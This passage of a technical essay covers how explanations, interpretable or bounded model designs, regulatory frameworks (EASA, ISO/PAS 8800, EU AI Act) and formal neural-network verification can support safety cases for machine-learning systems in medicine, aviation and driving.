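Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could help a doctor see what has to change before a patient is ready for extubation, though no hospital had used their model when they wrote. This use adds a hazard, because lowering a pressure setting might change the prediction without making the patient any better able to breathe. In one of the three counterfactuals for the 78-year-old woman, she even breathes faster and has less oxygen in her arteries. Jia and colleagues intend the examples only to draw attention to relevant information, and leave the plan to the doctor. A trial would have to show that doctors use them that way.

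Some operators do not have time to use an explanation. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of autonomous vehicles would benefit from one at the moment of a decision.

#### Investigating accidents

Accident investigators already know which input led to the harmful output. A local explanation can suggest which feature of that input was responsible, and investigators can test the suggestion by altering the feature and running the network again, if they have the recorded inputs and the exact version of the model. This supports a claim about the cause of that one accident, but a claim that a repair will prevent similar accidents needs tests on many other inputs.

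Investigators may learn more from a system's own records than from an attribution method. In the Uber crash, the records were revealing because they showed the sequence of changing classifications. Designers can prepare for such investigations by having the system log intermediate results that people can read, such as the tissue map in the retinal system.

### The defence of imperfect explanations

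Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a network computes, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. They answer critics including Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and could replace it. Her argument shows only that an explanation has to leave something out. For example, the statement that the multiplying brake would not have stopped the car at scores of 0.6 and 0.6 is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about that model.

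The defence rests on what users can do with an explanation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Human experts often give reasons that don't match the process by which they reached a judgement, and others rely on them regardless. On this view, doctors need a functional understanding of the system, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

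Hatherley and colleagues argue that a doctor can justify a decision by combining the explanation with information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it is weak. To reduce overconfidence, developers can make users wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before the system's recommendation appears. Hatherley and colleagues also call for thorough user training and close monitoring after deployment, and they reject the idea that any single technique should solve the whole problem of opaque systems.

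Most of this also applies to safety claims about a doctor and a system working together. There, the explanation is part of what is tested, like the layout of a display, so a good result supports the claim even if the explanation describes the network poorly.

The defence does not extend to claims about how the network will behave in untested conditions. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, but the real reason is fear of what the change would do to the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but it doesn't predict what the manager will do if money becomes available. Certifiers need that kind of prediction. The comparison with human experts has a similar limit, since licensing bodies judge doctors by examinations and supervised practice, not by the doctors' accounts of how they think.

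### When the explanation is faithful

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) ask what would follow if explanations were perfectly faithful. They discuss scientists who train a network on data about, say, the brain, and then treat an explanation of the network as a discovery about the brain.

A model is reliable if its outputs match those of the true relationship in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither property involves comparing the model's inner workings with those of that relationship, so together they cannot show that a feature reported in the explanation is part of how the world works. They can supply a candidate hypothesis, but even that needs outside support, such as established theory or an experiment.

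Oh and Jin develop this in three cases:

- A shortcut that fails elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, and swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful, but it took knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from to recognise the markers as a shortcut.
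- A shortcut that works everywhere anyone can test. Suppose the way staff position patients for an X-ray always goes with the diagnosis. A network that reads posture and one that reads disease then get identical results on all available images. Only a sick patient positioned like a healthy one could separate them. Researchers would have to create that case by altering an image, or find a hospital that positions everyone the same way.
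- A perfect model. A network might be right on every input and still reach its answers by a different route from the one nature takes.

The perfect model poses no problem for safety, because a safety claim concerns what a system does. A network that detected every pedestrian in its operating domain would meet the strict claim however it worked internally. Oh and Jin agree that reliability can be enough for prediction. The two shortcuts do matter for safety, because features that always occurred together in testing may occur separately in use.

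The weaning model may contain the kind of shortcut that testing cannot expose. Jia and colleagues regard its reliance on the ventilator mode as clinically sensible, since some modes do not suit a patient who is starting to breathe unaided. But clinicians choose the mode, and they may change it because they already think the patient is nearly ready. In that case, the network's prediction partly reflects their own judgement. Both interpretations are consistent with the same DeepLIFT score, and probably with test results from any hospital where clinicians set the mode. The difference would appear only if clinicians began waiting for the network's prediction before changing the mode.

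Safety engineers can investigate this more easily than Oh and Jin's scientists can investigate the brain, because the engineers' claim is partly about the network itself. They can run the network on the same patient record with only the mode changed and measure how much the prediction depends on the mode. But they can't tell from an explanation of the network whether that dependence is dangerous, because that is a question about how intensive care units work.

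### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for explanations for several reasons, only some of which concern certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) largely separates those reasons from the others. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* lists four building blocks in EASA's framework: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation.

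Learning assurance covers how developers build and check the model. Conventional development follows a V shape, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA's 2021 report with the company Daedalean describes a W-shaped version for machine learning. Developers set requirements for the learned component, manage the data, train the model and verify the training. They then implement the model, verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft, and check the data and learning independently before returning to the system's requirements. None of these steps requires a readable account of why the model produced a particular output.

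EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes explainability as the information users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the context. AI assurance is a separate theme that covers evidence that the system works safely within its operating domain, including robustness tests, control of the data and monitoring in service. Authorities receive both explanations and assurance evidence, but for different purposes. EASA also says the amount of evidence should depend on how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

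Explanations become less useful to operators as automation increases. At EASA's Level 1, AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it acts under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA (2026) consulted until August 2026 on a proposed third issue of its guidance, which extends to Level 3 operations where the human user may not be present. When no user is present, nobody can act on an explanation of a single output in time, so the safety case has to rely on learning assurance and on limits built into the system.

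EASA has begun turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month public consultation. Bailey (2025) explains in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still describing NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. Manufacturers could therefore use it as a guide to what EASA was likely to ask for, but it was not binding.

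The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It adapts existing standards to AI components, including those for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs inadequately (ISO 21448). It mainly requires an assurance argument for the AI component, supported by evidence about the data, the design, the testing and the operation of the vehicle. An explanation can be part of that evidence but does not replace the rest. The document is a specification for industry and has no legal force of its own.

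Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision.

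This right mostly does not cover the systems with the strictest safety cases. It applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, but excludes that annex's entry on safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act leaves aircraft and cars mainly to the rules for their own sectors, and a medical device such as the weaning model would normally count as high-risk under a different annex.

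The two kinds of explanation also have to meet different standards. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan at a slightly higher income, that is useful to the applicant as long as it is true in their case, even if it doesn't hold for anyone else. A certifier needs evidence about the whole operating domain. An organisation could answer every request under Article 86 truthfully without knowing how often its system fails.

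## Models built to be readable or bounded

Jia and colleagues chose an opaque network for the weaning task and then had to work out what it had learned. Designers can avoid some of that work by restricting the form of a model before training. They can keep the model simple enough for people to read, or build in a property that holds for every input, even if the rest of the model is unreadable.

### A readable model that exposed a dangerous rule

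A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f_d*(*x_d*),

where β₀ is a constant and training determines the curves. No curve depends on any other feature, so a plot of one curve shows everything the model does with that feature. When the model predicts a probability *p*, the score is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 0 then means 50%, and a score of −2.2 means about 10%. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps.

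In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained such models on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. They aimed to predict each patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the hospital would have used the model to decide who got that treatment, and following it could have meant sending people with asthma home. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so the rule made the model's predictions for them more accurate.

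Researchers had first found the rule in the mid-1990s, when they compared several learning methods on pneumonia data. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned one stating that asthma lowered risk, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they still ruled out the networks for a clinical trial because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks contained. There might have been one for pregnant women, for instance, who might also have received unusually aggressive care.

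The worry seems to have been justified, because the 2015 model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The earlier project had not noticed either pattern.

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct the asthma term. Engineers can set it to zero, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Zero is also wrong, because people with asthma are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, and the records contain few such cases from which to estimate how much higher. Features that go with asthma, such as wheezing, may still carry part of the effect. Reading the model revealed the error, but correcting it took medical knowledge from outside the data.

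Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for health insurers, who presumably want to know what happens to patients under the care they actually receive.

This is a strong reply to the argument from medicines that evidence of reliability is enough. If the test data share the flaw, the model's measured reliability won't reveal it, and someone has to look inside the model or run a trial to find it.

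### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Hatherley and colleagues answer her claim that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. Her other arguments are more practical.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information. If the people filling in the form get 1% of the items wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing.

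A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply it without a computer and see what it leaves out.

COMPAS also shows how an explanation can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model fitted to another model's scores can reproduce them using different features.

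The COMPAS example has limited relevance to learned systems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin acknowledges that it would be readable if its owner published it. The example is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that a short list of rules could replace a network that detects pedestrians.

She makes two proposals for regulation. The stronger one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make developers report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This comparison would fit easily into a safety case, where an assessor could see how much accuracy the developer had gained by accepting an opaque model.

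### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her theoretical argument concerns the "Rashomon set", the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects a large set of different models to do about equally well on noisy problems, where the features don't fully determine the outcome. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York from old and messy records, no complex method beat logistic regression, and the readable model let power engineers spot problems in the data. Recognising objects in images is not noisy in this sense, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language.

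Her theory therefore gives the least support to readable models on the problems where safety engineers find opaque models hardest to avoid. Detecting pedestrians from a car, for example, is a problem with little noise.

On tabular data, readable models perform worse than the leading methods in recent benchmarks, though the gap varies a lot. *TabArena* (2025) uses Elo, the chess rating system, to compare methods that include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model built from small decision trees. In one comparison, the best EBM scored 1292 and the leader, a neural network, scored 1569. On the usual reading of Elo, that 277-point gap means the network should win on about 83% of datasets. Elo measures how often a method wins, which can make small differences look large. The average gap to the best method on each dataset was 14.4% for the EBM and 6.4% for the network.

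*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents a readable model that adds interactions between features only where the data support them. The model closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap between additive models and XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of decision trees, when predicting quantities, and 31% when predicting categories.

How much accuracy a readable model loses seems to depend mainly on how features combine. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) tested several additive models on bicycle-hire data. An EBM with one curve per feature had a typical error of about 100, and adding pairs of features cut it to 49. On a diabetes dataset, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.825 for a linear model and only 0.831 for an EBM with pairs. This fits Rudin's account of noisy problems and the observation in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with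 Localised Architectures* (2026) that additive models do worse where interactions among many features dominate. The pneumonia data were closer to the diabetes case. Caruana and colleagues got an AUC of 0.858 from their additive model with pairs, 0.849 from boosted trees and 0.846 from a random forest.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and programs that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities, and no method was consistently best at predicting categories. The study can help an engineer choose a readable method, but it can't show whether readable methods are less accurate than unreadable ones, because it compared readable methods only with each other. It cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy.

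Opaque models have since improved. Tabular foundation models are networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, gives the TabArena standings for October 2026, in which models of this kind hold the leading places. LightGBM, an ensemble of trees that was within 40 points of the top in the 2025 comparison, is now 25th of 99 methods, about 370 points behind sixth-placed TabFM. Rudin wrote that complex networks "can't" make a dent on noisy problems. These results count against that, unless the benchmark's datasets are much less noisy than the ones she had in mind. Some of the progress may benefit readable models too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs the curves of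 an additive model, which people can inspect.

The evidence for images is older and comes mostly from people who design readable networks. Rudin describes prototype networks, which classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, says that many such techniques sacrifice no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. But only the last step of a prototype network is readable. The layers that compute how similar two heads are remain as opaque as before, and they may respond to something other than what a person sees in the two pictures. There is no comparable claim for text, where Rudin acknowledges that complex networks dominate.

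A safety case needs a model that meets the requirement, which need not be the most accurate one available. A readable model that meets it is enough even if other models are more accurate, but if only the opaque model does, the readable one is no use, however clear its reasoning.

#### Readable in principle

An additive model can still be too complicated to read. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The model had over 4,000 terms and matched the best opaque method, with an area under the curve of 0.783. Nobody could examine every term carefully, so the researchers sorted the terms by importance for each patient. This explains individual predictions well, but a rule like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among terms that rarely rank near the top.

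Koike adds that the curves and heat maps of standard additive models are often so irregular that an expert cannot compare them with established knowledge. His model sums a few terms, 15 in the main tests, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most two features. Its error on the bicycle data was 66, compared with 49 for the EBM with pairs and 100 for the EBM without them.

### Limits that come from a model's form

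A bounded model has a structural guarantee from the start, so engineers do not have to establish that property by testing.

#### Monotonic networks

A monotonic model never lowers its output when a chosen feature rises and the others stay the same. One way to build a monotonic network is to forbid negative weights along every path from that feature to the output and to use only units whose output never falls as their input rises. No layer can then turn an increase into a decrease. With ReLU units, however, the output can never level off once it starts to rise with the feature. Such a network could not represent how the risk of dying from pneumonia changes with age, because Caruana and colleagues found that the risk levels off above 90. Designers who need such shapes have to use other units.

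If engineers know that a model is monotonic, a single test can guarantee its behavior over a range of inputs. The multiplying brake outputs 0.4225 when the camera and radar scores are both 0.65, which is above its threshold of 0.4. Because raising either score never lowers the output, the car brakes whenever both scores are at least 0.65. The test doesn't cover the case where the radar detects nothing. In that case, the multiplying and averaging brakes disagree even though both are monotonic.

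The pneumonia model's predicted risk fell above the age of 100, probably because the data contained very few patients that old, and Caruana fixed this by enforcing monotonicity. Engineers could also have required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, even in an opaque network, but they would have had to know about the asthma problem first. A network with only that constraint could still have learned that chest pain was protective.

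#### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Designers can limit how much a network's output changes by limiting each layer. If the network has a Lipschitz constant *L*, an input change of size *d* moves the output by at most *Ld*. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most *L*₁ and the next by at most *L*₂, the two together stretch them by at most *L*₁*L*₂. ReLU units never stretch distances, so designers only need to scale each layer's weights to meet its limit, then multiply the limits to get *L*.

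Suppose *L* = 2, so the output changes by at most twice as much as the input, and the output is 0.6 above the threshold for braking. An input change smaller than 0.3 moves the output by less than 0.6, so the output stays above the threshold. In general, an input change can't alter the decision if it is smaller than the margin, the output's distance from the threshold, divided by *L*. Engineers can calculate this limit for every input while the system is running, and it holds even against an attacker who searches for the worst possible change.

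A smaller *L* is useful only if the margins remain large. Halving the output, measured from the threshold, halves both *L* and the margin, so the guaranteed distance stays at 0.3. A network with a low *L* also cannot give very different outputs to inputs that are very close together, even when they need different decisions. If two inputs a distance *d* apart need outputs 0.6 above and 0.6 below the threshold, *L* must be at least 1.2/*d*.

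A known *L* has a further use, since limits on smoothness are what allow some post-hoc explanations and sampling tests to support firm conclusions.

#### Output layers that exclude forbidden combinations

The last layer can also make certain outputs impossible. Suppose a controller chooses between braking, accelerating, doing both and doing neither, and the network gives these options probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.05. A constrained layer sets "both" to zero and divides the rest by their sum, 0.6, which gives 0.50 for braking, 0.42 for accelerating and 0.08 for neither. The car will never brake and accelerate at once, whatever the network computes, but it may still accelerate towards a pedestrian.

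*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls such components shield layers and notes that similar methods can constrain a language model's output to a given grammar. For continuous outputs, a shield layer can enforce linear limits, such as a maximum combined force from several motors.

Some constraints are too complicated to build in this way. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give Sudoku as an example, where every digit depends on many others. A finished grid is easy to check, but no one knows how to make a layer that always produces a valid one quickly. They report that SATNet, a network that learns a softened version of the rules, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. They recommend having a conventional program enforce such rules.

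### What each kind adds to a safety case

The two kinds of restriction are independent. The asthma rule was easy to read but dangerous. The rules of Go prevent DeepMind's AlphaGo from ever making an illegal move, but as Chiatti and colleagues point out, it cannot explain why a move is promising. A bound also does not make a model useful. A network that outputs the same number for every input has *L* = 0, so no attacker can change its decision.

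Experts can review a readable model by comparing each term with what they know of the domain and asking about anything unexpected. This helps with Bloomfield and Rushby's innocuity task, which is very hard to carry out on an opaque network. Because experts read what the model computes, the safety case doesn't need a separate argument that the explanation is faithful. It does need evidence that the experts would notice a bad term, as well as the usual evidence about the data and the rate of dangerous errors. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and that some details may come from overfitting.

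An additive model can also provide guarantees. Suppose engineers want to show that the pneumonia model never rates a patient with a fever above 41.5°C as low-risk. If the model has no pairwise terms, they can add the constant, the lowest point of the temperature curve above 41.5°C, and the lowest point of every other curve. If the total is above the low-risk threshold, the claim holds for every possible patient. If it isn't, the engineers have found a combination of features that breaks the claim, and they can ask a doctor whether such a patient could exist.

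A bounded model supports a narrower claim but needs no expert to interpret it. The guarantee covers every input in the stated set, including those no tester thought of, so it can support Burton's strict claim for that one property. The safety case must also show that the property matters for the hazard and that the software implements the restriction correctly. For example, a limit on how far a controller's output can jump would help if the hazard were a sudden swerve, but would help little if it were a slow drift out of the lane.

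### Pixels and words

Both approaches work best when each input is meaningful on its own. Doctors understand temperature and age, so a curve for either one is informative, and an expert can say which way it should go. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would not be informative, and Rudin says that using only a few pixels, the equivalent of a short list of features, makes no sense. Monotonicity is also hard to apply to pixels, because a brighter pixel may be evidence for a pedestrian at night and against one in daylight.

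A Lipschitz bound on pixels gives a guarantee only over distances that are tiny compared with ordinary changes in a scene. Suppose an image has a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. Making every pixel one step brighter, which nobody would notice, moves the image by a distance of √1,000,000 × 1/255, or about 3.9. The guarantee in the braking example covers distances only up to 0.3. That would include a change of 0.29 in a single pixel, but not a passing cloud or a pedestrian taking a step to the side.

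Constraints on the form of language are easy to enforce. A grammar can ensure that a medical assistant's reply gives a dose as a number below a stated maximum, but not that the dose is right for the patient. Nobody has a grammar that separates harmful from helpful advice in ordinary sentences.

Designers can sometimes confine the opaque part of a system to perception and make everything after it readable or bounded. In NeurASP, an example used by Kong and colleagues, a network reads the digits in a picture of a Sudoku puzzle and a conventional solver fills in the rest. The completed grid always obeys the rules, given the digits the network read. But if the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver may return a valid solution to a different puzzle.

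## Proving properties of a trained network

Designers have to choose a built-in bound before training, but engineers can also try to prove that an already trained network has a property they need. They use a program called a verifier, which takes the network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output lacks the property. It may find one, which disproves the property, or prove that none exists. If it runs out of time first, the engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

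A proof of this kind has the form of Burton's strict claim, with the input set replacing the assumptions about the operating domain and the property replacing the safety guarantee. It covers far more inputs than any test programme could. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down, the photograph has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions, and a single proof can cover them all.

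### How a verifier reaches an answer

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units,

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

and suppose that engineers want to prove that *y* is at most 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of possible values at each step. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. An upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. It doesn't refute the property either, because no input gives *y* = 2. Both units would have to output 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture the connection between the two units.

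Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1. The second receives a number that is never positive, so it outputs 0, and *y* is at most 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, the units swap roles, and *y* is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits the problem and tries again on each part.

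Verification can take a long time because of undecided units, those whose input could be either positive or negative. Once the sign is known, a ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and both cases are easy to analyse. Each undecided unit therefore adds two cases to consider, and *n* of them can produce 2*ⁿ* combinations. With 50 undecided units there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second. In the small example, one split settled both units, but a large network rarely has such a convenient split. A practical verifier needs bounds tight enough to dismiss a whole branch without checking its subcases.

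Straight lines give tighter bounds than intervals. For any *u* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*u*) is never more than (*u* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any splitting. The lines keep track of *x*, so it cancels. But at *u* = 0 the line is half a unit too high, and in a deep network such gaps build up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split after all. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on this combination of linear bounds and branch and bound, running on graphics processors.

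Verifiers can split the input range, as above, or split on the undecided units one at a time. Splitting the range works well when the network has only a few inputs. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits the range for smaller problems and splits on units in larger networks. Some tools first use the network's gradient to look for a counterexample, since a single input that violates the property is enough to disprove it.

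### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of the system's 45 networks recommends whether and how to turn. A network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five outputs, one for each recommendation. The system issues the recommendation with the lowest output.

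Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. A typical one is that a network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write such properties because the inputs are physical quantities and anyone who understands flight can say what the advice should be in certain situations. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

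The same team later extended four of the properties to all 45 networks. With the other six checked on one network each, that makes 186 checks, which the annual verification competition still uses. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 three verifiers completed all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved 139 and refuted 47.

The proofs cover every combination of the five inputs within the stated ranges. The refutations, a quarter of the total, each give engineers a specific input to examine. The network may give dangerous advice on that input, or the property may be stricter than safety requires. If the advice is dangerous, engineers can retrain the network and run the check again.

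### What verifiers can do now

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger set of problems, with 3,618 checks on 553 networks. Tools gained ten points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Most of the networks have fewer than ten million weights, and the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million, while large language models have billions.

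The 2025 results give an idea of how often verifiers succeed. In the main track, α,β-CROWN, which also won that year, answered 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95%), proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. All 124 problems it left open concerned image classifiers. The table gives its results on some tasks from the main track and from a second track of less widely supported problems.

| Task | Weights | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
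|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Screening sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Setting power flows in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
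| Classifying photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The 95% figure depends heavily on which problems people submitted. The sentence filters, which are tiny, account for 1,080 of the 2,699 problems, and without them the share falls to 92%. But the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems exclude images that a simple method could handle, which makes those results look worse than they would on ordinary images.

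How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN resolved every query about VGGNet-16, but in some of those queries only one pixel could change. It failed on over a third of the queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights, where every pixel could change and the networks contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

Two networks with identical outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by adding undecided units to a network without changing its outputs. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One set of problems includes networks whose training penalised loose bounds, so that verifiers would have less splitting to do.

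Developers often simplify a network to make verification feasible. One team gave its transformers fewer layers than usual and replaced one of the standard operations. The same team also replaced the main part of an object detector based on YOLOv2 with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. These results are therefore better evidence of what engineers can prove about networks designed for verification than of what they can prove about the networks companies already use.

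### Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. To expose them, the α,β-CROWN team built a set of 50 problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. In the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of these false properties as proved. CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers designed the test.

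SobolBox made similar mistakes for a more basic reason. It estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs. Its developer describes its "proved" results as high-confidence but unsound. It received 33 penalties on 100 problems with known answers.

Engineers who rely on a proof therefore need some reason to trust the tool that produced it. They can run several verifiers built on different code. It would be safer still if the verifier wrote out its proof in a form that a small separate program could check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. The need for this may be growing. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it over two months with an AI coding assistant and call it "vibe-coded".

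Rounding causes another kind of error. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors may add up a layer's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

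This affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the results under two rules, one exact and one with a tolerance of a millionth. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved. None of these counted as errors under the exact rule, but 19 did with the tolerance. This may be partly because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software used to check counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

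Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a stricter bound than they need. The small example had to satisfy *y* ≤ 1.5 and the proof gave *y* ≤ 1, so an error of a millionth makes no difference. PyRAT can also allow for rounding within the proof when it runs on an ordinary processor. Neither precaution covers changes made to the network after the proof. If developers compress the weights to fit a small onboard computer, they get a different function and have to verify it again. EASA's process calls for such checks on the form of the model that will fly.

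### From the model to the real system

Even a flawless proof is about a mathematical object. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what has to be true for it to apply to a machine in the world. They call a property proved of a model an abstract guarantee, *Ĝ*, and the corresponding fact about the real system in its environment an operational guarantee, *G*. Assumptions *A* connect the two:

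(the model satisfies *Ĝ*) and (*A* holds) ⇒ (the real system satisfies *G*).

For a collision-avoidance network, *A* would include the assumptions that the sensors measure the other aircraft's position accurately, that the flight computer runs the same network the verifier analysed, and that the aircraft turns as advised. If any of these is false, the theorem is still true but no longer shows that the aircraft is safe.

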